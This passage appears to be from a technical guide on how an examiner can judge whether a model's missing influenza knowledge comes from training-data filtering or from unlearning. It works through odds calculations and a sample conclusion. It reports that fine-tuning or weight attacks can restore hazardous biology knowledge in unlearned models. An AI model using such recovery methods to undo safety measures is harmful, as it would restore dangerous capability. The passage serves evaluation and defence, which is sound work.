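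Suppose that six of the ten unlearned models in the calibration set and three of the ten filtered ones show losses that follow similarity. On its own, this sign would also double the odds of unlearning. Multiplying the two factors to get 4 to 1 is right only if the signs are independent within each group of models.

The two signs are unlikely to be independent, because both come from the same adjacent questions. A precise filter, for example, removes very little text about other viruses, which gives a low ratio. The share of text removed also varies too little between topics for the losses to follow it clearly, and the few losses that remain tend to be on the topics most similar to influenza. Filtered models that show one sign will therefore often show the other.

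The examiner should count the models that show both signs together. If the signs were independent, about 3.6 of the ten unlearned models and 0.9 of the ten filtered ones would show both, which gives the factor of 4. If the actual counts are five and two, the correct factor is 2.5, and even odds become 2.5 to 1, or a 71% probability of unlearning instead of 80%. The examiner who began at 3 to 1 in favour of filtering would still favour it, at 6 to 5. If every model with one sign also had the other, the second sign would add no evidence.

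If the provider offers fine-tuning, the examiner could get more evidence by training the model on unrelated text and then repeating the influenza questions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the circuit-broken models quickly regained hazardous biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

Training on the topic itself gives a similar contrast. Che and colleagues tested attacks on the weights or activations of eight unlearned models. The most effective attack raised seven of them to between 57% and 71% on WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 70%. The eighth, TAR, scored 36%. They also report that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo unlearning, whereas the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related text.

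Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of retraining to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. This seems to contradict the point above, but loss on text can fall when a model picks up their style and vocabulary. In the filtered 521-million-parameter model from Section 6, this retraining did not reduce the excess loss on medical questions. An examiner who uses this test should measure recovery with factual questions that don't appear in the training text.

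### Two cases in which the verdict reverses

The calibration set contains different types of filter and unlearning method, but the developer used a particular one. Suppose the developer publishes its filter, and it is precise. A narrow filter does much less damage to neighbouring knowledge than a broad one (Section 4), so the examiner should compare the model only with models that had precise filters. If eight out of ten of those have a ratio of 0.14 or lower, the factor for unlearning is 0.6/0.8, and even odds become 4 to 3 in favour of filtering, although the examined model's scores haven't changed.

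The opposite error is possible when a model has wide losses. A second model might also score 28% on influenza but get 50% on adjacent topics, 68% on prerequisites, 74% on general biology and 75% on unrelated subjects. It has lost 22 points on adjacent topics, so its ratio is 0.52. Its losses fade with distance, as people expect from filtering. If four of the ten filtered models and one of the ten unlearned ones have a ratio that high, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of filtering.

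But the developer might have used a broad unlearning method, such as NPO with a retain set that hardly covers virology. If eight out of ten models unlearned this way have a ratio of at least 0.52, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of unlearning.

| Ratio | Filtered models in the comparison | Unlearned models in the comparison | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Mixed, 3 of 10 this low | Mixed, 6 of 10 this low | 2 to 1 for unlearning |
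| 0.14 | Precise filters, 8 of 10 this low | Mixed, 6 of 10 this low | 4 to 3 for filtering |
| 0.52 | Mixed, 4 of 10 this high | Mixed, 1 of 10 this high | 4 to 1 for filtering |
| 0.52 | Mixed, 4 of 10 this high | Broad method, 8 of 10 this high | 2 to 1 for unlearning |

An examiner usually knows neither the filter nor the unlearning method, and in that case should calculate the odds under several plausible assumptions and report the range. The second sign is more useful for the model with wide losses, because when the average loss is 22 points, some topics can have lost far more than others. This makes it easier to see whether the losses follow removed share or similarity.

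### A conclusion the examiner could defend

For the first model, with the longer set of adjacent questions, the examiner could write:

The model scores 28% on influenza questions, which is close to guessing, while a comparable model scores 70%. It scores 6 points lower than that model on related viruses (95% interval 3 to 9). It shows no clear loss on prerequisites or general biology, though the test could have missed a loss of 4 or 5 points. Among the calibration models, this pattern was about 2.5 times as common after unlearning as after data filtering. This is weak evidence for unlearning, because there were only ten models of each kind and all were much smaller than this one. A precise filter could produce the same scores, so the results are consistent with the developer's statement that it filtered influenza out of the training data. A description of the filter, or permission to fine-tune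 the model on unrelated text and repeat the test, would provide stronger evidence.
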